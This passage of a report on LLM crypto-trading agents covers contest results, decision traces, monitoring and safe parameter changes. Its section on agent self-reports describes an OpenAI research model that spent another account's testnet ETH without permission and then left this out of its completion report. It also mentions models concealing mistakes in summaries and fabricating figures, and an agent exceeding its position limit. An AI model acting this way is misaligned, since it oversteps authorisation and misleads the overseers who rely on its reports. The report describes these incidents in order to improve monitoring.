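These results make a large advantage unlikely but don't rule out a modest one. Over DXAP's 69 days, a Sharpe ratio of 1 for the whole fleet would produce a t-statistic of only about 0.4.

In DX Terminal Pro, which used real money, the median vault ended at 0.492 times its starting value and 16.2% of vaults made a profit. Fees could account for much of the loss. At 2.3% per swap, an agent that swapped its whole balance about 30 times in the 21 days would have lost half of it even if prices had not moved. The figures also don't isolate the agents' skill, because there is no comparison with buying and holding the same 12 memecoins.

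Owners as a group did much better than the median. They deposited 4,984 ETH and withdrew 4,589, or 92%. Larger vaults may have earned more or left more of their ETH uninvested, but Barton and colleagues don't explain the difference.

### Comparing models on recorded decisions

If the agents had no advantage with one model, a better model may not give them one. In June 2026 DXRG replayed 416 recorded situations with Claude Fable 5 and two versions of Qwen 3.7. It scored each decision by its regret, which is how much less it earned than the best choice available in hindsight. The models' average regrets ranged from 263.27 to 264.37 basis points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. However, all the situations came from seven days, so the test could have missed a real difference.

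The models differed more in consistency. DXRG removed the option of not trading and gave each model the same situation three times. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases, while the two Qwen models changed theirs in 90% to 95%. But all three chose trades about as well as chance. Running the 416 situations cost $203.61 with Claude Fable 5 and $8.25 with the cheaper Qwen model, so on this evidence an owner would have paid about 25 times as much for decisions of the same quality.

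*When Agents Trade* also suggests this, since switching between its five models changed the results less than switching between agent designs. It tested older models over a short period, but it is independent of DXRG.

### Following rules and making money

Hygentra's four agents, which Naja and colleagues studied, did better. Their 2,627 positions between February and August 2026 earned an average of 0.050% each after trading fees, so an extra cost of five basis points per position would have wiped out the profit. Most of the positions were simulated, and the returns leave out the hourly payments on perpetuals.

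The average also hides large differences between the agents:

| Agent and strategy | Positions | Average return | Win rate | Win rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2, reversals | 178 | +0.836% | 55.1% | 46.1% |
| Agent-4, trends | 593 | +0.062% | 50.8% | 48.0% |
| Agent-3, breakouts | 349 | +0.028% | 42.7% | 41.7% |
| Agent-1, momentum | 1,507 | −0.043% | 42.5% | 44.6% |

The last column comes from the sizes of the agent's wins and losses:

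break-even win rate = average loss / (average win + average loss)

Agent-1's average win was 1.14% and its average loss 0.92%, so it had to win 44.6% of its trades to break even. It won slightly fewer than that and lost money, even though its average win was larger than its average loss.

Agent-1 also kept to its rules. Its stops contained 95.7% of its gross losses, close to the 97.5% for all four agents. But stops limit losses without making the next trade more likely to win. When Naja and colleagues recalculated Agent-1's results as if every stop had worked perfectly, its average return improved only to −0.023%.

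Agent-2, the most profitable agent, had a limit of five open positions, but in one run it exceeded that limit for 28 days and held as many as seven. Its profit doesn't excuse this, because the owner had not agreed to the extra risk. The profit may not reflect skill either, since about three-quarters of Agent-2's positions were bets on falling prices, in a period when bitcoin at one point fell by 29%. After grouping trades by day, Naja and colleagues found that even the gap between Agent-2 and Agent-1 was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

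A developer should therefore test separately whether an agent obeys its rules and whether it makes a profit, and can expect an answer about rules much sooner. A single breach shows that a limit doesn't work, and any trade could reveal one, whereas profitability takes years to establish. The Hygentra data can't show what an owner would have earned, because about 89% of the records lack the position size.

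### Alpha Arena and other live contests

The first season of Alpha Arena, the best-known contest between trading models, lasted 17 days in October and November 2025. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gives the final results:

| Model | Return | 
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% |
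| GPT-5 | −62.7% |

Together, the models lost 28% of their money. Over 17 days, a strategy needs an annual Sharpe ratio above 9 to reach a t-statistic of 2. Qwen made only 43 trades, often with high leverage, so a few of them could have decided its rank. Nof1 ran one copy of each model, so the results can't show how much two copies of Qwen would have differed. Nof1 acknowledged at the time that the sample was small and warned against using one run to name a best model, but news reports treated the ranking as a measure of ability, as in Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*.

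The next season, 1.5, began in November 2025 and lasted about two weeks. Eight models traded tokens that track US technology stocks, in four contests with different conditions. In one contest they had to use strict stops, and in another they could see their rivals' results. Business Standard reports that the combined portfolio lost about a third of its capital and that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20 won with an average gain of 12% and made money in all four contests, according to a post by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, cited in ForkLog's *AI model Grok 4.2 wins Alpha Arena trading tournament*. The other seven models therefore had two profitable results out of 28.

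GPT-5.1 came second and Gemini 3 third. The top three places went to newer versions of the three models that had finished at the bottom a few weeks earlier. The new versions may have been better traders, or the stock market may have suited them, but an owner choosing from the first ranking would have had little reason to pick any of the three.

Grok won the contest in which it could see its rivals' results, making 158 trades while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. Qwen had traded little when it won the first season, and Gemini had lost heavily with 238 trades. Fees make it plausible that Grok won because it traded less, but two winners are not enough to establish this.

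The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 such contests. Every one had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. Having a profitable model in every contest is weak evidence of skill, because if each of eight models had an independent 25% chance of making a profit, at least one would do so in 90% of contests. The median results are more informative, although most of these contests were short and the Alpha Arena models date from 2025, well behind those available now.

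Azhang concluded that language models can't make money by themselves and need sophisticated software around them. Nof1 is building a system for creating trading agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Public contests may also understate what the best private agents can do. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, expects anyone whose agent works to keep quiet about it.

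Nof1 plans a longer second season that will include its own models and further experiments. One of these is a buy-and-hold comparison, which the first season lacked. Sina reported on 27 November 2026 that the second season had not yet begun.

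## Recording and reading the agent's logs

An account balance can show that an agent did badly, but not whether the owner's instructions, the model, the checks or the software that sent the trades were at fault. To find out, the developer needs a record of every decision, and the blockchain holds only part of that record.

### What the blockchain leaves out

When an agent buys ETH with 30,000 USDC, the blockchain records the address that signed the transaction, the contract it called, the tokens that moved, the fee and the block. If the transaction reverts, the blockchain still records the attempt.

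The blockchain doesn't record why an agent bought, or whether a program or a person started the transaction. Yu and colleagues found that even a public wallet therefore can't prove that an agent is autonomous. The blockchain also omits decisions that don't lead to a transaction, so an owner can't use it to find out why the agent held a token through a crash. DX Terminal Pro's 7.5 million invocations produced about 300,000 on-chain actions, so about 96% of the invocations left no record on the blockchain.

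### What a complete trace contains

A trace fills these gaps by linking everything that belongs to one decision, from the owner's settings to the settled trade.

| Field | What to store | What the developer can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Settings version | Every slider, limit and strategy in force at that moment | Whether the owner had already changed the instructions |
| Prompt | The exact text the model received, with the version of the template | Whether an instruction reached the model |
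| Data shown | Each price and balance, with its source, block and time | Whether the model misread a number or received a wrong one |
| Output | The model's whole reply, including its reasoning and proposed action | What the agent tried to do |
| Check results | Each check, the values it compared and the result | Which limit stopped a trade |
| Transaction | Its hash, status, amounts and fee | Whether the trade settled, and at what price |
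| Resulting portfolio | Balances read from the blockchain afterwards | Whether the next decision started from correct holdings |

*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* reports that DX Terminal Pro kept a record much like this for each invocation. The records totalled roughly 70 billion tokens, or about 9,300 per invocation. At around four bytes per token, that is some 280 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk, so a developer has little reason to keep only a sample.

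The version numbers are easy to neglect. When Barton and colleagues analyse a DXAP decision, they look up the settings and prompt template that applied to that turn rather than the current ones. The DXAP agent that kept following a deleted strategy opened 31 of its 32 positions on the basis of that strategy, and was still citing the text three weeks later. A developer with only the current settings would probably conclude that the agent had invented the strategy. The earlier settings show where the strategy came from and point to a fault in the agent's memory.

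Algithami proposes a standard format for the check results, called the Policy Decision Record. It is meant to let an auditor verify which rules a system enforced, whatever software the system runs on.

### One failed trade and four possible causes

Suppose an owner with 100,000 USDC has told the agent to spend 30,000 of it on ETH whenever the price falls 5% in a day. On Tuesday ETH falls 6%, from $3,000 to $2,820, but that evening the account still holds no ETH. The developer opens the trace for the first invocation after the fall and reads its fields in order, looking for where it went wrong.

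The problem may already be in the settings. For example, a second instruction with the same priority may tell the agent to keep at least 80,000 USDC in cash. The purchase would have left 70,000, so the agent couldn't obey both instructions. The prompt contains both, and the output is a decision not to trade. A better model wouldn't have helped, so the developer has to ask the owner which instruction matters more.

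If the settings are consistent, the developer compares the prompt with the output. If the prompt gives ETH's daily change as −6.0%, but the output gives a fall of 0.6% and states that the condition isn't met, the model has made an error. If the prompt had given −0.6%, the same output would have been correct, and the developer would have to fix the market data instead.

The logs may also show that the model proposed the right purchase but the simulation returned only 9.8 ETH. At the oracle's price, 30,000 USDC should buy 10.64 ETH, and the owner accepts a shortfall of at most 2%. The agent would have received 8% too little because depositors had withdrawn most of the pool's money during the fall. The check correctly rejected the trade, so there is no bug to fix, though the developer might let the agent try a smaller order or another pool.

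In the last version, every check passes and the software sends the transaction with a gas limit of 150,000 units. A swap needs about 185,000, so the transaction runs out of gas and reverts. The agent pays a fee of about $4 and receives nothing. Of the four causes, only this execution fault leaves any trace on the blockchain.

*Operating-Layer Controls* mentions two more possibilities, an impossible risk setting and an outdated memory, and warns that all of these look like the same error without the full trace. A developer who blamed the model each time would rewrite the prompt and fix only one of the four cases above.

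Readers need to treat the model's written reasoning with more caution than the other fields. In DXRG's test of token names, for example, the models' explanations left out the names' influence on their choices. A developer who suspects that a particular field caused an action can change only that field, replay the invocation several times and see whether the action changes.

### Totals that mislead

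Developers also use traces to calculate success rates, which can omit failures that the individual traces record correctly. For example, DX Terminal Pro's 99.9% settlement rate excludes rejected outputs. Suppose 1,000 outputs propose a trade, the checks reject 200, and 799 of the remaining 800 settle. The settlement rate is 99.9%, but only 79.9% of the proposals became trades. DXRG counted rejected outputs separately, and Barton and colleagues list the 99.9% figure as a limitation because it comes from a single internal source. Developers can avoid this confusion by reporting the count at every stage.

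"Success" can also mean different things in different parts of the software. In one DXAP test, 14.9% of tool calls failed while the transport layer, which carries messages between programs, reported success because the messages had arrived, even though they contained errors. If such failures were independent, an agent making five calls in a turn would encounter at least one 55% of the time, and a dashboard built on the transport layer's reports would miss them.

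DXRG describes several other mistakes of its own:

- One program read only the last of the five messages in a turn, so the analysis missed the earlier ones.
- An apparent trading advantage turned out to be an artefact of timestamps, and DXRG withdrew the claim.
- DXAP's fee rose from 4.5 to 14.5 basis points per side on 22 June and later fell to 5.5. Opening and closing a $5,000 position therefore cost $4.50, $14.50 or $5.50 depending on the date, and a comparison of raw profits would partly have measured the fee.

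Barton and colleagues also warn against counting only closed positions. If a new prompt makes agents hold their losing positions longer, the record of closed trades will improve while the accounts get worse.

### Why an agent's own report is weak evidence

DXAP's agents noted hourly income, but the simulator never paid any on its 14,596 completed orders. The notes may reflect how perpetuals usually work rather than the simulator's behaviour. The error could affect later trades, because an agent may keep a position open if its notes record income of $2 an hour. Barton and colleagues therefore calculate profits from the completed orders and ignore the agents' figures. For the same reason, ordinary code should write the log and include the agent's text only as a record of what the model wrote, which may differ from what happened.

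A report can also mislead by leaving things out. On 26 June 2026, an internal OpenAI research model spent test tokens from an account it had no permission to use. OpenAI had asked the model, a member of the GPT-5.6 Sol family, to update a crypto trading prototype and deploy smart contracts on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum where deployment still requires a fee, although the tokens have no market value. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* quotes OpenAI's statement that it had not supplied a funded wallet or given the model permission to spend from an account it found independently.

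An OpenAI research model found a funded account and paid fees from it without authorisation. Its reasoning log shows that it considered whether it had permission, then decided that the spending was acceptable, partly because the tokens were worthless (The Block, *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization*, 2026). The model then reported that the task was complete and did not mention the account or the spending. OpenAI found out on 25 September, 91 days later, during an audit of earlier runs (Grigera Naón, *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, 2026).

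From the first day, the transaction was visible on a public test network and the log contained the model's reasoning about permission. But the signature was valid, so the transaction looked normal, and nothing in the final report prompted anyone to look further. A program that compared each transaction's sender with a list of the agent's own wallets could have caught the spending within minutes, without anyone reading the reasoning. It would have had to monitor the network connection itself, because an agent with internet access can send transactions without using the developer's tools. OpenAI has since added safeguards against live internet access in similar cases, and its monitoring now covers all model activity and alerts security staff if a model gets online without permission.

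This was one coding run with worthless tokens, so it can't show how often a trading agent would do the same with real money. The model's excuse that the tokens had no value wouldn't apply to real ETH. OpenAI is more broadly concerned that a model can act on its own estimate of the harm instead of the account holder's permission. The omission isn't unique. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* describes two cases that OpenAI had disclosed on 16 September. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol put instructions into task summaries to conceal mistakes from users. In the other, a model made up figures that it couldn't retrieve. OpenAI said its disclosures were not meant to indicate how common such behaviour is.

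### How many alarms are false

An owner with real money at stake can't wait three months for an audit, so it's natural to want software that reads each decision as it happens and raises an alarm. DXRG tested whether a program could pick out the orders that would later end in liquidation. A small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, read the information in front of the trading agent, followed by the order the agent had written. A classifier then estimated the risk from the small model's internal activity. With the threshold set to flag the riskiest 10% of about 6,390 orders, the results were:

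| | Later liquidated | Not liquidated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 71 | 568 | 639 |
| Not flagged | 134 | 5,617 | 5,751 |
| Total | 205 | 6,185 | 6,390 |

The check missed almost two-thirds of the liquidations, and eight out of nine of its alarms were false. It still caught 71 liquidations, whereas flagging 10% of orders at random would catch about 20. But a simpler check based on 25 ordinary measurements caught 57, so reading the text with a language model added only 14.

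Barton and colleagues call the result provisional. The small model improved on the 25 measurements only after it had read the order itself. The check might therefore stop a dangerous order before the software sends it, but it can't warn the developer that an agent is about to write one. In addition, the labels come from DXAP's simulator, which liquidated positions later than the real exchange would have.

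Most of the false alarms arise because liquidations are rare. The check flagged 35% of the orders that ended in liquidation and 9% of the others, but there were 30 times as many of the others. If one order in five led to a liquidation, about half of the same check's alarms would be correct.

The value of the check depends on what happens to a flagged order. If the software blocks it, the owner avoids 71 liquidations and gives up 568 other trades. Blocking is worthwhile if a liquidation costs more than eight times the average profit on the other trades. If each liquidation loses $1,000, for example, blocking breaks even when the other trades average $125 in profit. Barton and colleagues give no profit figure for the 568, so we can't tell whether blocking would have paid. If flagged orders went to a person instead, that person would have to review nine of them to find one real danger. It would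 be cheaper for the code to halve the position, so that a false alarm costs only half the profit.

### Publishing the logs

Outsiders may also want to read the logs, particularly people deciding whether to trust the agent with their money. DX Terminal Pro's settings, strategies and trades were public, but DXAP's raw logs contain user identifiers, and DXRG publishes only aggregate figures from them. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate DXAP's results from the original records.

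Public instructions are useful to competitors too. If an owner writes "sell if the profit reaches 40%" on a blockchain, anyone can look up the purchase price, work out when the agent will sell and sell just before it. Selling first is worth more when more vaults have similar instructions.

In *The CoinAlg Bind*, Fábrega, Austgen and colleagues (2026) prove that this conflict is hard to escape for collective investment algorithms, which are trading strategies that a group of investors share. They measure privacy by the gap between the trades the public can predict and the trades the algorithm makes. They call an algorithm unfair if an insider who knows its next trade can extract more money from it than an outsider can. Two of the paper's co-authors, Jay Yu and Amy Zhao, also co-wrote the study of agent treasuries.

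The paper first proves that an algorithm can be unfair only if it is at least partly private. If the public could predict the trades as well as the insider can, an outsider could make the same profit. A partly private algorithm isn't always unfair, because some secrets are worth nothing to a trader.

Full transparency removes the insider's advantage but lets everyone else see how the algorithm will trade. Suppose a transparent algorithm expects to make $1,000 on a purchase. If it faces an arbitrageur only once, transparency costs it nothing, because it can set its maximum price just above the current one. Anyone who buys first pushes the price past that maximum, so the algorithm's order fails and the arbitrageur gains almost nothing.

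Over many trades, though, the arbitrageur can threaten to make every order fail unless the algorithm raises its maximum price and gives up, say, $200 of each profit. The algorithm should accept, because keeping $800 is better than keeping nothing. Carrying out the threat costs the arbitrageur money, so it is credible only if the arbitrageur has committed to it in advance, for example through a smart contract. The proof shows that an arbitrageur can force the algorithm to give up some of its profit, but not how much it would give up in a real market. It also assumes that the algorithm always makes the same trade in the same situation.

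Fábrega and colleagues estimated the size of the losses by simulating trades in two Uniswap pools, using data from June 2024 to July 2025. In one run, sandwich attacks cut a transparent algorithm's profit by 27.6%. Sending the trades through a private channel didn't prevent this, because the attacker could run the same algorithm and predict them. A private algorithm that leaked only whether it was about to buy or sell lost 17.8%. An attacker who copied the transparent algorithm's trades one block early took nearly all its profit.

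The simulated algorithm always knew the future price, so it had much more profit to lose than a real agent. A rival would have gained little by copying DXRG's agents, which had no measurable advantage. A sandwich attack, however, can profit from the price movement a trade causes even if the trade is a bad one. Small trades in large pools were safe in the simulations. In a pool with a 0.05% fee, the attacker pays at least 0.1% in fees to buy and sell, which is more than they can make from an order that barely moves the price.

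In conventional finance, regulation lets fund managers keep their strategies secret while discouraging insiders from exploiting them. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Fábrega and colleagues expect less regulated markets to depend on technical measures instead. They suggest using published code on secure hardware to choose the time of each trade at random, so that no insider can see the choice in advance. They also propose a reward for anyone who can prove a leak by predicting the trades. If a fair coin decided each trade, a guesser would get 20 in a row right only about once in a million attempts, so a run like that would be strong evidence of a leak.

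A developer can also publish each trace after a delay, once its instructions no longer help anyone predict a trade. The developer publishes the trace's hash when the agent makes the decision, so anyone can later compare it with the hash of the released trace to check that nobody has edited it. A match doesn't prove that the original trace was accurate or complete, but outsiders can partly check this against the blockchain. If the vault made a trade that has no trace, either the log has a gap or someone other than the agent used the key.

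## Changing parameters while the agent is running

A trace can show that a setting is wrong, but correcting it can also cause losses, because the agent may be holding positions and will run again within minutes. The developer has to decide whether the evidence justifies a change and how quickly to make it.

### Frozen, manual and automatic settings

A developer can leave the settings alone for a fixed period, have people change them, or write a rule that changes them automatically. After 24 revisions, DXRG froze DX Terminal Pro's prompt and model for the 21 live days, so any difference between the first week and the third had to have another cause, such as the market or the owners. If DXRG had revised the prompt every week, it would have had three one-week records instead of a single three-week record.

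Keeping the prompt fixed meant that DXRG had to leave known faults in place, including the invented reasons for not trading. Vaults also became more alike. Barton and colleagues measured the overlap between two vaults by dividing the number of tokens held by both by the number held by at least one, and the average rose from 0.304 to 0.473. Some of this rise was probably unavoidable because the game kept eliminating tokens, but DXRG couldn't have reworded the prompt to discourage crowding.

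Freezing the parameters suits a short experiment, but an agent that runs for a year will encounter new fees and new contracts, and a person or an automatic rule has to respond to them. People can deal with events that nobody planned for, but they are slow and they forget. An automatic rule works at any hour but responds only to the variables in its formula.

### From reason to rollback

Take the $100,000 vault again, with a 1% slippage tolerance and no cap on sales. Suppose that nine of the agent's twelve attempted sales reverted during a sharp fall, and the developer wants to raise the tolerance on sales to 2%. A careful change has seven steps:

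1. Reason. The developer records the fault and the evidence, which here is nine traces in which the price moved more than 1% before the sale reached a block.
2. Proposed value. The request gives the old value, the new one and the most the change could cost. The agent can sell up to $150,000 and buy up to $50,000 a day, so the worst daily slippage loss rises from $2,000 to $3,500.
3. Replay test. The developer reruns the failed sales with a 2% tolerance, along with some sales from a calm week. If only two of the nine would have gone through, the change isn't worth its cost.
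4. Approval. The owner has to agree, because the change increases the possible loss.
5. Staged release. The new tolerance applies only to sales below $1,000 for the first week.
6. Check that the change took effect. The developer reads the tolerance from the next signed transaction, since a settings page may show a value that the agent isn't using.
7. Rollback. Before the release, the developer decides what would reverse it, such as average slippage above 1.5%, and keeps the old value ready to restore.

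Rollback restores the setting but not any money lost in the meantime, which is the main reason to start with small sales.

For the sixth step, the developer can search the version numbers in the traces for any order that still used the old version an hour after the change.

### Which changes should wait

A change that only restricts what the agent can do next should take effect immediately. Examples are pausing purchases, lowering the cap per trade and removing a token from the list of permitted purchases. If a pause is a mistake, the agent misses a few trades. Raising a cap or adding a contract should take effect only after a delay, because a mistaken increase can lose most of the vault, and a thief with the settings key would also want an increase.

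A timelock is a contract that holds a change for a fixed time before applying it, while anyone can see the pending change. If a thief raises the cap from $5,000 to $100,000 at noon on Monday, a one-day timelock keeps the old cap in force until noon on Tuesday. The owner can use that time to cancel the change or withdraw the money, but only if someone notices the change. A six-hour timelock may be useless to an owner who checks the account once a day.

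A minimum delay between changes limits how often a parameter can move, but it gives nobody a chance to examine the first change before it takes effect. It can also delay a correction. Aave, the lending protocol described earlier, uses such delays, and according to *aave v3 risk stewards*, they apply in both directions, so after an increase the same waiting period has to pass before a decrease.

*[ARFC] Manual Risk Agents (manual AGRS migration)*, a proposal for Aave, would replace a three-day delay with a two-day delay and a one-day timelock. One company would submit each change, and another could cancel it during the timelock. Because the timelock would also delay emergency changes, the proposal includes an immediate way to cut an asset's deposit and borrowing caps to 1. This would stop new deposits and loans without affecting existing ones.

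Some changes that sound cautious affect existing positions. Suppose a developer lowers the maximum leverage from 5 to 2 and the code applies the new limit to open positions. The agent then has to sell 60% of each position that was at the old maximum, possibly during a crash. Except in an emergency, it is safer to apply the lower limit to new positions at once and reduce the old ones gradually.

Emergency powers also have to belong to the people who will need to use them. Aave has an emergency committee of seven people, any four of whom can pause its markets. But they couldn't pause its Umbrella reserve tokens, so pausing those during a recent incident required a full governance vote. LlamaRisk's *[ARFC] Risk Stewards Cooldown Reduction & Umbrella Pauser Role Reassignment* proposed giving the committee that power. LlamaRisk is a risk management company that Aave partly funds. An agent's owner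 can find this kind of gap by pausing the agent once before an emergency.

### Automatic rules and their limits

An automatic rule usually calculates a target and then limits how far the parameter can move towards it. For example, a developer might want the cap per trade to follow the size of the pool, so that a purchase never raises the price by much. If b is the largest permitted step, the rule is

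upper limit = (1 + b) · current value

lower limit = (1 − b) · current value

next value = the target, or the nearer limit if the target is outside this range

Suppose the cap is $5,000, b is 10% and the rule runs every three days. If growth in the pool raises the target to $9,000, the cap rises to $5,500 at the first update, $6,050 at the second and $9,000 at the seventh. The limit on each increase reduces the effect of false readings. If someone deposits a huge sum for an hour to make the pool look deep, the cap rises by 10% at most.

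However, the rule allows ten increases of 10% in 30 days, which together could multiply the cap by about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰), from $5,000 to nearly $13,000. The developer therefore also needs a cumulative limit. For instance, the rule might not be allowed to raise the cap more than 25% above the value a person last approved, so the cap would stop at $6,250 until someone approved a new starting point.

Aave, for example, is a large protocol whose token holders vote on major decisions. Between votes, small groups called risk stewards can change parameters within limits that a contract enforces. LlamaRisk's proposal lists the limits in force when it was written. The last column of the table below shows how far ten maximum steps in the same direction would take each parameter.

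| Parameter | Largest step | Minimum delay | Possible increase in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on deposits or loans of an asset | 100% | 72 hours | 1,024-fold |
| Base borrowing rate | 1 percentage point | 72 hours | 10 points |
| Extra interest when deposits run short | 20 points | 72 hours | 200 points |
| Liquidation threshold | 0.5 points | 72 hours | 5 points |

The liquidation threshold has the tightest of these limits, and lowering it can push existing borrowers into liquidation. The limit on caps is so loose that protection depends mainly on someone noticing a problem after the first step or two.

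LlamaRisk nevertheless proposed halving the 72-hour delay for caps and interest rates. It had lowered many caps to just above actual use, and the delay was then blocking ordinary growth, which is a fair objection to slow increases. A tight cap with a short delay may well be safer than a loose cap with a long one, because it leaves an attacker less unused room at any moment. But with a 36-hour delay, a cap could double 20 times in 30 days, a million-fold rise. A cumulative limit would prevent that without slowing the first increase.

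Chaos Labs, then Aave's other risk manager, automated some of these decisions. When deposits used up enough of a cap, its software ran simulations to decide whether to change the cap, according to Aave DAO's *[ARFC] Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Activation*. In Chaos Labs' *[ARFC] Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Constraint Specification* (2025), the company reported 140 updates on three blockchains and called the system highly robust while asking Aave to approve rules for it.

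An automatic rule can move a parameter in the wrong direction even when the size of each change is limited. Aave charges extra interest when nearly all of an asset's deposits are out on loan, to encourage borrowers to repay. In February 2026, loans of WETH, a token version of ETH, reached 99.85% of deposits. LlamaRisk's *Retro* (2026) found that the automatic rule first responded to the shortage by cutting this extra interest. The rate parameter also spent more than 125 hours below the minimum in the rule's published specification, so evidently nothing outside the rule enforced that minimum.

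### The wstETH liquidations

A more expensive failure followed on 10 March 2026. It involved wstETH, a token that represents ETH earning rewards for helping to run the network. Its exchange rate against a related token, stETH, rises slowly as rewards accumulate, and Aave uses this rate to value deposits. To prevent anyone from inflating the rate and borrowing against a false value, Aave applies a ceiling:

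ceiling = reference rate + allowed growth per second × seconds since the reference date

If the live rate is above the ceiling, Aave uses the ceiling instead. The reference rate and the reference date therefore have to match.

Chaos Labs had built an automated agent to keep these parameters up to date, and this was its first update. According to *Post-Mortem*, the company's account of the incident, the stored reference rate was 1.1572. The agent calculated that it should be 1.2282, the rate from seven days earlier, but the contract allowed an increase of only 3% every three days. The stored rate therefore rose only to 1.1919, while the reference date, which had no such limit, moved to seven days earlier. Adding seven days of growth gave a ceiling of about 1.1939, below the live rate of about 1.229. By these figures, for the ceiling to reach the live rate, the lower reference rate would have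 needed a date about four months in the past.

Aave now valued wstETH about 2.85% too low, enough to liquidate 34 accounts that had borrowed close to their limits. The liquidations totalled about $26 million, and liquidators took 10,938 wstETH in exchange for repaying loans. The error cost the borrowers about 499 ETH, mostly because liquidators bought the borrowers' deposits at the false price. Aave recovered 141.5 ETH and planned to compensate the borrowers for the rest from its treasury.

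LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026), a same-day report now available only as a copy on another site, puts the damage at $1.03 million, which matches 499 ETH at that day's price. It reports that Aave's governance had authorised the agent only about two hours earlier. All 47 liquidations happened within about two minutes, but correcting the rate took just over four hours.

The 3% limit in this incident worked as written, but it stopped a correct change halfway and created a combination that nobody wanted. The same thing could happen to a trading agent. Suppose a developer widens a stop from 2% to 8% and cuts the position from $5,000 to $1,250, to keep the planned loss at $100. If a rule allows the position size to change by only 10% at a time, the agent ends up with a $4,500 position and an 8% stop, and risks $360. When settings depend on each other, the system should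 apply all of the changes or none of them.

The two companies disagree about the cause. Chaos Labs, answering questions about its *Post-Mortem*, accepted responsibility for operating the agent but described the failure as a narrow edge case, because the stored rate had gone more than a year without an update. LlamaRisk pointed out in its own *Post-Mortem*, a reply in the same discussion, that the 3% limit was public and never changed, so the agent's software should have allowed for it. LlamaRisk had an interest in blaming the software, because it was asking for the power to co-sign such updates. But the arithmetic supports its argument, since anyone who knew the stored rate and the limit could have calculated the ceiling in advance.

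LlamaRisk suggested running each update on a copy of the chain first and comparing the new ceiling with the live rate. Chaos Labs said it would add a similar check and have people step in when the limits would spread a correction over too many updates. LlamaRisk also wants a review before Aave approves any such agent, to work out what would happen if the agent made the most extreme update its limits allow. An owner can review a trading agent's automatic rules in the same way.

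Manual updating contributed to this failure because it let the reference rate go stale. LlamaRisk had supported automating the updates partly for that reason. Chaos Labs then left Aave, and its automated updates stopped after 8 April. According to LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management*, LlamaRisk and Aave Labs took over the work by hand, and both must sign every change. LlamaRisk's *Monthly Community Update* (2026) lists 13 proposals for steward changes in August, as well as a new automated system for one type of collateral, which was awaiting a vote. Automatic rules should have an alarm for when they stop, because the last value stays in force and slowly becomes wrong.

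### Stops that were off and a strategy that stayed on

Between 13 and 25 August 2026, Hygentra's software couldn't carry out its agents' stops or targets. Naja and colleagues report that a configuration flag had switched off both functions during a move to new infrastructure. The agents were placing real orders on Hyperliquid during that period, and Bitcoin rose by more than 7% on two of the days. Thirty positions eventually closed through other processes, such as jobs that reconcile the company's records with the exchange.

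Naja and colleagues recalculate the agents' results without the 30 positions, though they don't estimate what the outage cost. The sum of Agent-4's returns per trade falls from 37.0 to 29.6 percentage points, and Agent-3's goes from a gain of 9.9 to a loss of 4.7. The outage trades therefore improved both agents' recorded results, but this was luck, because the positions had no working limit on their losses. The recorded results may also be too favourable, because when the software restarted, it booked overdue stops at their declared prices, whatever the market price was by then.

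A profit like this can hide a failure that a loss would have exposed. To check for the failure directly, the developer can set an alarm for any position that stays open more than a minute after the price passes its stop. A flag that disables a safety function should switch itself off after an hour unless someone renews it. Before planned maintenance, the developer can stop new purchases and place stop orders on the exchange itself, so they don't depend on the software being moved.

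One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted. The deletion changed the settings but not the agent's behaviour. Barton and colleagues don't report how many other agents did this or what it cost.

After a strategy changes, it is safer to leave the agent's older notes out of the next prompt than to search the prompt for the deleted text, because a search would miss a paraphrase in the notes. Labelling each note with the settings version in force when the agent wrote it shows which ones to leave out. The agent loses some useful observations, but its balances and purchase prices come from other records. The developer also has to cancel any triggers the agent set under the old strategy and ask the owner whether to keep or sell the positions it opened.

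### When losses justify a change

An agent can lose five trades in a row by chance, even if its strategy is profitable overall. Hygentra's Agent-3 finished slightly ahead while winning only 42.7% of its trades. If each result were independent, an agent with that win rate would have two or three runs of at least five losses in every 100 trades. An owner who changed the strategy after each run would be changing it needlessly about once every 40 trades.

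Switching to whichever agent did best last week is no more reliable. Naja and colleagues compared 13 pairs of consecutive weeks, and the top agent changed in seven of them. If the rankings were random, it would have changed in about nine, and chance could easily explain the difference. DXRG's tests of identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart show how large the noise can be. In two further pairs of agents, one agent made $17 while its copy lost $38, and another made $9 while its copy lost $75. If a developer had reworded the prompt of one agent in each pair, the new wording would have appeared to make a difference of $55 or $84.

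Barton and colleagues warn that frequent retuning also selects settings that happened to trade in the latest market and penalises strategies that wait for rare events. For example, an agent that buys only after crashes should do nothing in a calm month. A developer who loosens its conditions to get more trades has replaced the strategy rather than improved it.

A simple rule is to treat faults and losses differently. A single trace showing a wrong price, an ignored instruction or a limit that didn't work is enough to justify a repair. After a loss without a fault, a worried owner can justifiably reduce the position straight away, because that is easy to reverse and doesn't depend on a theory of what went wrong. Changing the strategy needs more evidence. The developer should write down why the new strategy ought to work and test it beside unchanged copies of the old one. As a rough threshold,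 it should be ahead by at least twice the typical difference between identical copies before it replaces the old one.

This rule shouldn't apply to stopping the agent, because it could keep a bad strategy running for a long time. An owner doesn't need proof that an agent is bad to stop risking money on it. The shutdown level in the owner's mandate should take effect whether or not anyone has found the cause of the losses.

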